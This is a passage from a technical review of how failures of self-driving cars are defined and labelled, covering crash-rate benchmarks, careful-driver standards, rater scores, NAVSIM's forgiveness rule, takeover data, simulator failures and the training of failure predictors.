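Risk can also shift from one group to another even when the total falls. Koopman and Widen cite a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In their own example, total deaths halve, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Waymo's figures partly address this objection, since they show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. They do not show whether a smaller group, such as road workers or children near schools, is worse off.

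The mix of remaining crashes also changes. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of what is left. Rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, only 48% in Waymo's figures, so they make up a larger share, about half of its injury crashes compared with a sixth of the human benchmark. Waymo's cars are probably not at fault in many of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

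A crash rate is therefore a useful test of a whole fleet, as long as someone also checks who gets hurt and how. It cannot show whether the system failed at a particular moment, because neither one crash nor one hour without a crash establishes how the fleet's rate compares with the human rate.

### The careful and competent driver

Negligence law offers a human standard that applies to single events. Koopman and Widen define negligence as a failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A liability rule for automated vehicles can apply the same idea to each crash that a vehicle causes. Under such a rule, the manufacturer is liable if the vehicle did less to reduce the risk than an attentive, sober human driver would have done, and not otherwise.

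In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, automated vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. The fleet passes a test based on total deaths. Each of those crashes is still a failure under the negligence rule, because a careful driver would have stopped.

British law uses a similar standard for approving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer overall. The first aim is harder to meet than matching the average crash rate, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose the average is 4 crashes per million miles and the rate for careful drivers is 3.3. A system with 3.6 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average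 driver but less safe than a careful one.

Two experts could still apply "careful and competent" differently to the same crash. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, reduces that disagreement for a few motorway situations by specifying how quickly an attentive driver reacts and how hard they brake. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. They reach full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared, 0.6 seconds later. The system must avoid the crashes that this driver would avoid.

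Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres a second slower than the automated vehicle, and holds its speed. The model driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap before braking and about 9.5 metres more while slowing to the other car's speed, or 21 metres in all. A crash therefore counts as a failure if the gap was 25 metres when the danger became noticeable, but not if it was 15 metres, because the model driver would have crashed too. The calculation does not depend on what a recorded driver did.

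The standard can excuse too much. A computer that started to brake after 0.3 seconds would need a gap of only about 12.5 metres, so it could have avoided the crash at 15 metres. Excusing that crash may suit a regulator, but a label for failure prediction should still count it as a failure.

The model driver also covers very little of what drivers do. It brakes in a straight line for a car that is already visible, but it provides no standard for deciding whether to pass a parked van. In situations like that, somebody has to judge the driving.

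### Asking people to rate the driving

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, tried to find measurements that agree with such judgements. They extracted 126 metrics of driving quality from studies of human drivers, many of which tested the effects of factors such as tiredness or phone calls. They kept 26 that they could compute in a simple simulator with one car and no other traffic.

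Jahangirova and colleagues then recorded a lane-keeping network driving three tracks, along with damaged copies of the network that drove visibly worse. Sixty-three people with driving licences watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent). The raters agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement, most groups scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and the researchers dropped two groups that scored lower.

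Average distance from the centre of the lane matched the ratings best, with a correlation of −0.64 over 96 clips, followed by the number of line crossings at −0.54. Across all tracks, 13 of the 26 metrics had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings, and 25 had one on at least one track. The second criterion is lenient, because 26 metrics on three tracks make 78 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. Some correlations changed sign between tracks. Average steering angle had a correlation of −0.55 with the ratings on one track and +0.47 on another, so a threshold that flags bad driving on the first would penalise good driving on the second.

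Jahangirova and colleagues turned the metrics into a failure test with one threshold for each metric. A stretch of road passes only if every metric is within its threshold:

m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ

They set the thresholds from the undamaged network's own driving. If its distance from the lane centre never exceeded 0.5 metres, for example, the threshold could be 0.5 metres, and the undamaged network would never trigger a false alarm. They also tried stricter thresholds, which caught more of the damaged copies but allowed a few false alarms. They excluded copies that crashed or crossed a line, since those are easy to catch.

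Finally, they applied the thresholds to a different network and 33 damaged copies of it. A test with two metrics caught all 33 copies but raised false alarms on 2 of the 28 stretches of road (7%). A test with seven metrics caught 24 copies (73%) and raised no false alarms.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because a copy counted as caught if it raised an alarm on at least one stretch, and each copy had up to 28 chances to do so. A test that raised alarms randomly and independently on 7% of stretches would catch 87% of the copies. The second result is better evidence, because random alarms could catch 73% of the copies and leave the undamaged network alone only if their rate was low and the clean record was luck.

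Human judgement also plays only a small part in the final test. The ratings determined which metrics were eligible, and 25 of the 26 were. The thresholds came from comparing a network with its damaged copies, so a failure means driving worse than the undamaged network. No rater said where acceptable driving ends. A team that wants a human standard could instead set the thresholds from the ratings, for example where the average rating falls below 3.

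### Several rated paths for each scene

Waymo's collection of unusual driving scenes uses ratings more directly. Its rater feedback score compares a model's plan with the three paths that Xu and colleagues' raters marked out of 10 in each scene. Each path has a zone of tolerance around it, which is larger at the five-second check than at the three-second check and shrinks at low speed. A plan inside a zone receives that path's mark. If a plan falls outside every zone, its score decreases exponentially with distance, to a minimum of 4.

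Suppose the raters give 9 to waiting behind the parked van, 8 to passing it with plenty of room and 3 to squeezing past at full speed. A plan that passes with plenty of room scores about 8, even if the recorded human waited. The minimum score for a path the raters consider safe and feasible is 6, so we can label a plan a failure if its rater feedback score is below 6. Neither waiting nor passing with plenty of room then counts as a failure.

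However, the score still measures distance from the rated paths, so a good fourth option that nobody drew will score poorly. Because the score has a minimum, it also cannot separate a slightly odd plan from a disastrous one once both are far from every rated path. The label is best where the raters have covered the realistic choices, and a collision check is still necessary because the tolerance does not account for nearby obstacles.

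### Similarity to the spread of human behaviour

Another approach compares a model with the range of things human drivers do. Waymo's simulated-agents challenge uses this approach to judge the simulated traffic in which developers test driving models. Unrealistic traffic makes a poor test, so the challenge rewards behaviour that resembles recorded traffic.

Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* explains how the score is calculated. The model under test drives each scene 32 times. Software collects measurements such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, and sorts them into histograms. It then looks up how probable the recorded human's values are under those histograms. The score is a weighted sum of nine such probabilities, in which collisions and road departures each count for a quarter.

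This tolerates variety better than displacement error does, because a model that sometimes waits behind the van and sometimes passes gets partial credit whichever the human did. But averaging the probabilities can reward copying the majority over matching the human mix. Suppose 70% of drivers wait and 30% pass. A model that waits in 70% of its runs gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.7 when the human waited and 0.3 when the human passed, so it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always waits averages 0.70. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would give the model with the right mix the better score.

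Cornelisse's main criticism is that the score rewards models for reproducing human errors, including errors that never happened. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded human paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the dataset represents ordinary driving. A model still gets a higher score if it "collides" in the same scenes.

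To measure the effect, Cornelisse compared a perfect copy of the human drivers with an imaginary driver who follows the same paths but never collides or leaves the road. The error-free driver scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard. On scenes without recorded collisions or road departures, a perfect copy scores 0.82. The recorded errors probably explain only part of this 0.10 gap. The two outcomes each have a weight of a quarter, so failing to reproduce 4.2% and 16.3% of them lowers the score by about 0.05. The rest may come from differences between the two sets of scenes.

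The score also barely depends on how badly a model drives in any one run. Adding a single collision to every run lowered a perfect copy's score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of one run barely changed it. The calculation records only whether each run contained a collision, and one run out of 32 has little weight.

The challenge's designers present it as a test of realism, as Cornelisse acknowledges, and not as a test of whether a car is fit for the road. A realism test can reasonably require simulated drivers to err as often as real ones. If the same requirement defined failure for a self-driving car, it would count safer-than-human driving as a defect. Cornelisse proposes making collisions and road departures strict limits and measuring resemblance to human drivers separately.

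### Forgiving what the human also did

NAVSIM's second version uses the human driver in another way, as an excuse. Its extended PDM Score includes checks on matters such as staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. If the recorded human fails one of these checks, every plan passes it in that scene. With m for a plan's result on one check, the rule is:

m = 1 if the human failed the check; otherwise m is the plan's own result.

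The rule exists because Cao and colleagues found annotation errors and justified manoeuvres behind human violations, and penalising a planner for these would be unfair. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirm that strict scoring without forgiveness can give zero even to a replay of the human's own drive in busy scenes.

Unlike displacement error, this rule does not require a plan to copy the human. But it treats the human's failure of a check as proof that the check is unreliable, whatever the plan did. If the human left the lane to pass a van, the rule also excuses a plan that wanders out of the lane for no reason. It likewise excuses any plan that runs a red light the human ran.

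### When the human reference breaks

An August 2026 audit by Wei and colleagues shows how badly the rule can distort scores when the human reference is wrong in nearly every scene. They tested NAVSIM with a planner that cannot detect other road users and drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. Any sound score should rank this planner well below a replay of the human drive. On their machine, with the software versions that NAVSIM's documentation specifies, the blind planner scored 79.6 out of 100 over 12,146 scenes, while the human replay scored 74.0.

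The trigger was a numerical fault. Before simulating a path, NAVSIM discards the path's speeds and recalculates them by solving a system of equations. One of the standard mathematical routines gave badly wrong solutions on this set-up. In a case that Wei and colleagues examined closely, it put the car's starting speed at −491 metres a second instead of about 12.5. As a result of such errors, half of the human replays ended up more than 7 kilometres from their intended path, and half of the blind planner's runs ended up more than 68 kilometres away.

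A car 7 kilometres off course fails the road, direction and lane checks, so the software recorded the human as failing them in almost every scene. The forgiveness rule then passed every planner on those checks. It changed the blind planner's road result from fail to pass in 99.98% of scenes. The collision check still applied, but a car that has left the map rarely hits anyone. The blind planner failed that check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 10.7% for the human replay, possibly because the blind planner's car usually went further off course.

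Wei and colleagues separated the two causes by removing them one at a time.

| Speed calculation | Forgiveness | Human replay | Blind planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | on | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Faulty | off | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bypassed | on | 88.9 | 13.3 |

The scores are useless when the forgiveness rule is off, but the fault is obvious. When the faulty calculation is bypassed, the human leads by 75.6 points even with the rule on. The rule did not cause the fault, but it made the fault harder to notice by making the scores plausible.

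Driving straight ahead might also have earned some credit by luck, since many roads are straight. Wei and colleagues therefore built a second blind planner that follows the route on the map but still ignores other road users. It scored 79.2 with the fault and 45.1 without it. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty routine put the human replay back above the blind planner, by 62.8 to 43.9 with one replacement and 66.1 to 45.7 with another.

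The fault depends on the versions of several software libraries, which researchers seldom report, so Wei and colleagues could not determine how many published NAVSIM scores it affected, and their results do not show that published rankings are wrong. They recommend that researchers state those versions, report how often forgiveness turned a failure into a pass, and include a blind planner in every comparison. Reporting forgiveness would have exposed this fault immediately, because it is not credible that a human driver fails the road check in nearly every scene.

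A narrower rule could also limit the damage by forgiving a violation only up to the size of the human's own. A plan that crosses the lane boundary by 30 centimetres would pass if the human crossed it by 40, but a plan that drives along the pavement would not. The rule would still forgive a plan that runs a red light when the human did too, so red-light violations may need to count regardless of what the human did, unless someone has confirmed that the recorded signal was wrong.

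## Collecting failure labels from outcomes

A team can label failures without relying on a human reference drive by using outcomes, meaning what happened when the driving model drove or what its plan would have led to. Real crashes are the most direct outcome, but they are too rare to train a predictor on, partly because safety drivers prevent them. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as takeovers on test drives, crashes in a simulator and collisions calculated from the model's plan.

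### Takeovers on test drives

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) counted every disengagement as a failure and trained a predictor on the seconds before it. BMW supplied the data from development vehicles with safety drivers. Either the car handed back control because it had violated one of its safety requirements, or the driver took over because the situation looked too dangerous or complex. The labels cost almost nothing extra, since a company needs safety drivers on its test drives anyway.

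Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes a larger version. Six months of driving around Munich, on city streets and highways and in weather from sun to snow, produced 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn labelled the ten seconds before each one "failure", then picked the same number of ten-second clips at random from undisturbed driving and labelled them "success". Together, the clips last just over 14 hours. The "14 hours of autonomous driving" in the team's journal paper, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), probably refers to these clips, because the test drives took months.

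Next, Kuhn split each clip into about 70 overlapping three-second samples and gave each sample its clip's label. One network learned to classify the samples from the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn. A second used images from the front camera, and a third used the car's planned paths. Kuhn treated the car as a black box, so the method needs no knowledge of how the driving software works.

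The three networks classified 78.8%, 85.1% and 79.6% of the samples correctly. Averaging their failure probabilities raised accuracy to 89.1%. Seven seconds before a takeover, the combined predictor still detected over 86% of failures and raised false alarms on less than 15% of normal driving. But half of the test clips were failures, a far higher share than on the road.

The lead time of seven seconds is the longest the experiment could have shown, because the clips start ten seconds before the takeover and the predictor needs three seconds of data before its first output. Seven seconds is plenty of time for a driver who is already watching the road, but Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been paying attention took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

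### Early labels and easy comparisons

Labelling all ten seconds as failure assumes that the trouble has already begun when the clip starts. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 140 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds before the takeover, the first samples show an ordinary street where nothing has gone wrong. A predictor can predict their failure label only by recognising the kind of street where this happens. Kuhn accepts that some takeovers follow effectively random events and that no predictor will foresee them all.

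The normal clips cause a different problem, because the cars drove much faster in them, on average, than in the seconds before a takeover. Kuhn found that the network using speed and steering had learned to associate low speed with failure. Its typical mistakes were false alarms in slow normal driving and missed failures at higher speeds. Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from telling slow streets from fast roads.

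A harder test would pair each takeover with a normal clip at a similar speed, ideally from the same junction on another day. Accuracy would probably fall, but a predictor could no longer succeed just by recognising the type of road. The test clips should also come from places not in the training clips, because test cars in one city pass the same junctions repeatedly.

Random clips may partly explain why Kuhn's results look so much better than those in *BATON*, where predictors of takeovers in everyday driving did little better than guessing. The two studies also differ in their cars, drivers and inputs, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

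### What a takeover hides

Once the safety driver takes over, nobody can observe what the driving model would have done next. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash, but he uses disengagements because they are the closest thing to safety-critical failures that test drives provide in significant numbers.

The share of unnecessary takeovers depends on the driver. Suppose a car approaching stationary traffic normally starts to brake three seconds from a collision. A cautious safety driver takes over at four seconds, before the car would brake, and so creates a failure label at every queue. A patient driver waits until two seconds and takes over only if the car has failed to brake. Both drivers are testing the same software, but most of the first driver's labels result from caution rather than a failure by the car.

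Takeover labels also miss some failures. If a distracted driver doesn't take over when the car narrowly misses a cyclist, the near miss counts as undisturbed driving, and the team may pick it as an example of success.

Automatic disengagements have their own bias. Kuhn lists typical triggers, such as too little distance to another vehicle, too little confidence in a detected object or poor sensor data. A predictor trained on these disengagements learns to predict when the car will trigger one. If the company relaxes the distance limit, some failures disappear from the data even though the car drives as before.

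Manual takeovers are more informative than automatic disengagements because they include dangers that the car's own checks missed. Kuhn gives both types the same label but suggests separating them in future work. It seems worth separating them from the start, because a predictor could otherwise score well by forecasting automatic disengagements while missing most manual takeovers.

Labels from one fleet may not suit another. Kuhn describes an earlier method by Fridman and colleagues, which predicted when Tesla's Autopilot would disengage by comparing its steering with that of a second network. It predicted Tesla's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but on BMW's disengagements Kuhn's predictors beat the earlier method by at least 33%. This may be because Tesla owners and BMW test drivers take over for different reasons. Even within one fleet, a situation that led to a takeover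 under one software version may not be a failure for a later version.

A simulator can help show what would have happened without the takeover. The team rebuilds the scene at the moment the driver took over and lets the driving model continue. If the car handles the situation in nearly every run and the simulated traffic behaves realistically, the takeover was probably unnecessary.

### What California requires companies to report

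Unnecessary takeovers also distort public statistics, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles has decided to stop relying on those statistics. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department supports replacing disengagement reports because companies were likely to report too many routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

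The replacement is a report of each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. A test driver's takeover matters under this rule if the driver was responding to such a failure. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that stakeholders had asked for this measure.

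Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver, as the law blog Inside Global Tech explains. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the state is phasing in some provisions over several months.

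The new rule should remove many cautious takeovers from the count, but unlike the old rule, it requires someone at the company to judge whether a system failure caused the takeover. If the company takes "failure" to mean a malfunction, it may leave out cases that a failure predictor should learn from, such as one in which every component worked as designed but the planner still chose a dangerous gap in traffic.

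Hard braking and immobilisation take less judgement to label, because the car's own data show when it braked or stopped. Immobilisation reports also cover a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything, which a collision count would miss. But a record of hard braking does not show whether the car stopped for a child or a shadow, so someone would still have to check the reason before labelling the event a failure.

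### Failures in a simulator

In a simulator, nobody has to take over, so the car can keep driving until it crashes or leaves the road. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) collected 349 failures this way in *ThirdEye*. A neural network called DAVE-2 used camera images to steer a car around a closed track at a constant 30 miles per hour. The simulator marked a failure whenever the car left the track.

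A well-trained network rarely leaves the track in familiar conditions, so Stocco and colleagues had to induce failures. One way they did this was to change the weather for a network trained only in sunshine. The network drove 21 laps in severe conditions, including darkness combined with rain, snow or fog, and 30 laps in milder weather with rain, snow or fog at ten levels of intensity.

The other way was to keep the weather sunny and use a faulty network. Stocco and colleagues used faulty copies of the network made with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates developers' mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. They discarded copies that failed from the start and drove 20 laps with the rest.

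The faulty networks caused 66% of the 349 failures, or about 230 in 20 laps. Bad weather and darkness caused the other 119 or so in 51 laps. The faulty networks failed more than 11 times per lap, so many of their failures are probably the same mistake repeated at similar bends, and the data probably contain fewer than 349 different failures.

ThirdEye measures how strongly each pixel of the camera image affects the steering. In normal driving, the most influential pixels lie mainly along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, more of them tend to lie in the background. The version that tracks how this pattern changes from one image to the next predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44%, meaning that more than half of its alarms were false.

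The 98% is an average over three sets of failures, and the choice of sets strongly affects the comparison with SelfOracle, an older predictor that looks for unusual camera images. The table shows the share of failures that each predictor caught three seconds ahead.

| How the failures arose | ThirdEye | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 77% |
| Milder weather | 94% | 93% |
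| Faulty networks in sunshine | 100% | 54% |

If Stocco and colleagues had tested only in milder weather, ThirdEye would have caught hardly any more failures than SelfOracle. If they had tested only faulty networks, ThirdEye would have caught 46 percentage points more, because SelfOracle does badly when the images look normal and the fault is in the network. The researchers did not choose the mix of failures to match those of a finished product, and a company would be unlikely to release a network that leaves the road 11 times a lap. Neither comparison therefore shows which predictor would catch more failures on real roads.

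The labels also cover only one kind of failure, which is leaving the track. A car that stays on the track counts as successful even if it weaves between the edges, and a lane-keeping test cannot show whether it would stop for a red light or give way. A richer simulator can add those failures, but the team then has to choose the traffic and the rules as well as the weather.

### Plans that would hit recorded traffic

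Xiong and colleagues calculated the labels for their predictor, RiskMonitor, using a penalty that many planners already train with. This penalty, called a collision loss, is positive when a planned path comes too close to another road user. They ran four finished planners on recordings and computed the penalty for every plan, comparing the car's planned position at each point with where the other road users really were at that time. If any road user was within one metre, the label was "collision".

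The size of the penalty depends on how much the outlines overlap, not on speed, so a larger penalty does not mean a worse crash. Xiong and colleagues therefore recorded only whether the penalty was positive. RiskMonitor learned to predict this yes-or-no label from the planner's tokens, the lists of numbers the planner computes just before it outputs its own path and its forecasts for other road users. One version used only the tokens, and the more accurate version also used the distances between the planned path and the forecast paths.

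The labels include dangers that the planner missed, because they come from annotated positions and not from the planner's own perception. Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of the labelled collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. A rule that compares the plan only with the planner's forecasts cannot detect these collisions.

But most of the labels cannot represent real crashes. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the recorded moments count as collisions, and a new run of these moments starts every 26 to 45 seconds of driving, which is far more often than any usable car crashes. Many close passes count as collisions because of the one-metre margin, and the recorded road users cannot brake or move aside.

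The vehicle outlines raise the collision count because the calculation uses boxes that do not rotate with the vehicles. If a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide stands at 45°, the box enclosing it is a square with sides of about 4.5 metres. Much of that square is empty road, but a plan that crosses the empty part can still count as a collision.

Xiong and colleagues labelled UniAD's plans before the step that normally adjusts them to avoid collisions, so the car would never have followed some of the plans they labelled. Differences in details like this may explain why Xiong and colleagues counted 7.69% of VAD's plans as failures, while Advani and colleagues, also using a one-metre limit, counted 12.78%.

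A label this crude could still be useful if acting on it prevents crashes. Xiong and colleagues checked this in the simulator test with UniAD and emergency braking. They retrained RiskMonitor on 2,439 simulated drives and tested it on scenes not used for training. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision for each type of danger, along with the result for a simple rule that brakes if the plan overlaps with the planner's own forecasts.

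| Danger | No added braking | Simple rule | RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| From the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

RiskMonitor prevented 62.9% of the collisions, so its labels are related to real danger in these scenes. The simple rule achieved about three quarters of that reduction without training on any labels, although labels helped set its threshold. Most of RiskMonitor's advantage came from head-on dangers. Surprisingly, the version that used only tokens did better against these, with collisions in 43.6% of drives.

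The test cannot measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, because every scene was designed to be dangerous. Xiong and colleagues present the braking as a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for real roads.

### Errors that affect the driving decision

All of these labels apply to the whole car. A team can get many more by labelling the errors of a single component, but most such errors don't affect the drive. Kuhn also trained a predictor for a network that assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person, and counted every misclassified pixel as a failure. One annotated image therefore yields a huge number of labels, but a misclassified pixel in a cloud gets the same label as one on a pedestrian.

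In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) counted a wrong forecast of another vehicle's movement as a failure only if it made the car's own plan worse than expected. They measured this with the planner's cost function, a formula that gives a plan a worse score if, for example, it passes closer to another vehicle.

Their test starts with the forecast, which gives probabilities for many possible movements of the other vehicles. The software computes what the car's plan would cost under each of them, which produces a range of expected costs. It then observes what the other vehicles do and computes the plan's cost again with their real movements. If C is this real cost and q is the value that, say, 95% of the expected costs stay below, the forecast fails when

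C > q.

Suppose the software predicts that a car two lanes away will go straight, and it turns off instead. The forecast may be wrong by 20 metres after a few seconds, but the plan's cost barely changes, so the error does not count as a failure. If a car in the next lane drifts one metre towards the self-driving car, the forecast error is much smaller, but the cost jumps and the test records a failure.

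The threshold also sets the false alarm rate without any examples of failure. If the forecast probabilities are correct, the real cost exceeds q in only 5% of cases. Farid and colleagues found that their detector had a higher AUROC than the others they tested.

The label depends heavily on the cost function. If the function leaves out how close the car passes to cyclists, a bad forecast of a cyclist's path will never count as a failure. The test also flags only costs that are higher than expected. If the software wrongly predicts that a van will pull out and the car brakes sharply for it, the real cost may be lower than expected, and the needless braking counts as a success. Because the test must wait for the other vehicles to move, it detects errors as they unfold and gives less warning than a predictor that looks seconds ahead.

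### Learning only from successful runs

Some methods train without failure labels. ThirdEye, for example, learned what normal driving looks like and used the 349 failures only to measure its performance. It set its alarm threshold at a score that only 5% of normal driving should exceed.

Two methods for robot arms use the same idea. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* During each run, it scores how unusual the situation is compared with successful runs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that can change over the course of the task. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how much uncertainty there is in its choice of next action. It raises an alarm only when both are high, so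 an unfamiliar table does not set it off if the uncertainty is low.

Both methods set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits false alarms. In the simplest version, a team records 99 new successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the 95th score, another successful run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the 99, so it no longer applies when a robot moves to a different kitchen or a car moves to a different city.

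The guarantee also covers only false alarms. To find out how many failures a method misses, the team needs failed runs and a definition of failure to identify them. Failure is fairly easy to define for a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, but harder for a drive, which has no such simple end state. The team also has to apply a definition even earlier, when it chooses successful drives for training. If those drives include a lot of tailgating, the method will treat tailgating as normal and raise no alarm.

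Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe, according to a survey cited by Xiong and colleagues. A street full of people in carnival costumes may look unlike anything in the training data, but a careful car can wait. Conversely, SelfOracle missed almost half of the failures that faulty networks caused in ordinary sunshine. A method that learns only from successes can therefore be a good way to find unusual moments for a person to review, but its alarms are not failure labels until someone checks what happened.

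### Comparing the sources of labels

The table compares these sources with departure from the human path and with real crashes. The last column gives the question that a predictor trained or tested on each label would answer.

| Source of labels | Cost | How common failures are | Main bias | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the human path | almost none once a recording exists | as common as the threshold makes them | penalises other good choices | Will the model drive differently from this person? |
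| Takeovers | months of test drives | 2,549 in six months for BMW | depends on the driver's caution and the car's own limits | Will automated driving end soon? |
| Reported system failures | test drives and an investigation of each case | should be rarer than takeovers | depends on what the company calls a failure | Did a system failure affect the driving? |
| Induced failures in a simulator | a simulator and computing time | 349 in 71 laps for ThirdEye | researchers choose the faults and conditions | Will the car leave the road in these conditions? |
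| Plans checked against recorded traffic | annotated positions of all road users | 7.4% to 8.1% of moments for RiskMonitor | counts close passes, and other traffic cannot react | Does the plan come too close to where others went? |
| Forecast errors that raise the plan's cost | forecast probabilities and a cost function | depends on the forecasts and the threshold | misses whatever the cost function ignores | Did others' movements make the plan worse than expected? |
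| Successful runs only | many successful runs | none in training | treats unusual situations as failures | Is this run unlike the successful ones? |
| Real crashes | millions of miles | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo | too few examples, often from older software | Did the car crash? |

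## Training and testing a failure predictor

Whichever source of labels a team uses, it has to decide which recordings to train on, how far ahead to warn, how to learn from so few failures, and what threshold should trigger the alarm. Careless choices usually make a predictor perform better in testing than it will in a car.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Hecker and colleagues trained their predictor on recordings that were new to the driving model, and the predictor's test data must likewise be new to the predictor. At 20 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a predictor can score well just by memorising the first. Each drive therefore has to go entirely into one set or the other.

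In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models on Bench2Drive's 220 routes and recorded every collision, every red light or stop sign the car ran, and every departure from the route. For each model, they trained a failure predictor on 132 routes, used 44 as a validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and kept the remaining 44 for the final test.

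The predictor's inputs can also reveal the correct answer. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, from 2023, describes a detector of dangerous driving in a miniature city, where a person sometimes had to take over a vehicle around the time of a collision. The researchers ignored the detector's output just before and after collisions, because otherwise it could have been scored as correct for recognising the takeover instead of the danger.

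### The warning window

To train a failure predictor, a team labels the moments before each failure, so it has to decide how many seconds to include. A window that is too long includes moments when nothing has gone wrong yet, as some of Kuhn's ten-second clips probably did, while one that is too short produces warnings too late to use. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a collision predictor for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They chose a three-second window because earlier studies treat the period from 3 to 0.5 seconds before impact as the useful time for preventing a crash.

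How far ahead the predictor should warn depends on who or what responds to the alarm. A car travelling at 15 metres a second can stop in about two seconds, so three seconds' warning is enough for automatic braking. A passenger who first has to put down a phone needs longer.

### Learning from few failures

Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo in CARLA on a highway where other cars cut in, and at a busy four-way junction. Their highway training data contained 43,128 frames, of which 1,778 (4.1%) fell in the three seconds before a collision. Those 1,778 frames came from only 36 crashes, so the predictor had at most 36 independent examples of failure, even though the researchers had filled the road with dangerous manoeuvres.

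A predictor that never raised an alarm would have been right in 96% of those frames, and ordinary training can produce a predictor that behaves much like this. Teams usually address this by giving mistakes on failures more weight, but that distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 4% of moments are failures and the team counts each of them 24 times. Failures and successes then have equal weight in training, and the predictor will output a risk of 50% for a moment whose real risk is 4%. It can still rank moments correctly by risk, but the team has to correct the probabilities afterwards on unweighted data.

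Another remedy is to collect more of the examples that the predictor gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly took simulated scenes with large prediction errors, varied them slightly, ran Apollo again and retrained the predictor. With the same six hours of simulation, this gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, up to 13.2 percentage points higher than using random scenes or searching for crashes. The scores were measured on dangerous moments that the predictor had previously missed. A team that trains this way also needs test drives with the normal mix of scenes, because the extra training data contain far more hard cases than a car would meet.

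*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) instead trains the predictor in stages, with a higher proportion of critical moments at each stage. Its tests used a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot, so they don't show how well the method works in traffic.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

A predictor outputs a risk score, and the team has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues chose thresholds on the test routes themselves, so that no more than 5% of normal frames raised an alarm. This is a fair way to compare predictors, but a real car's threshold has to be set without labels from its future drives. They also fixed the thresholds on the validation routes and applied them to 220 new routes. Between 2.66% and 6.36% of normal frames then raised an alarm, depending on the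 driving model.

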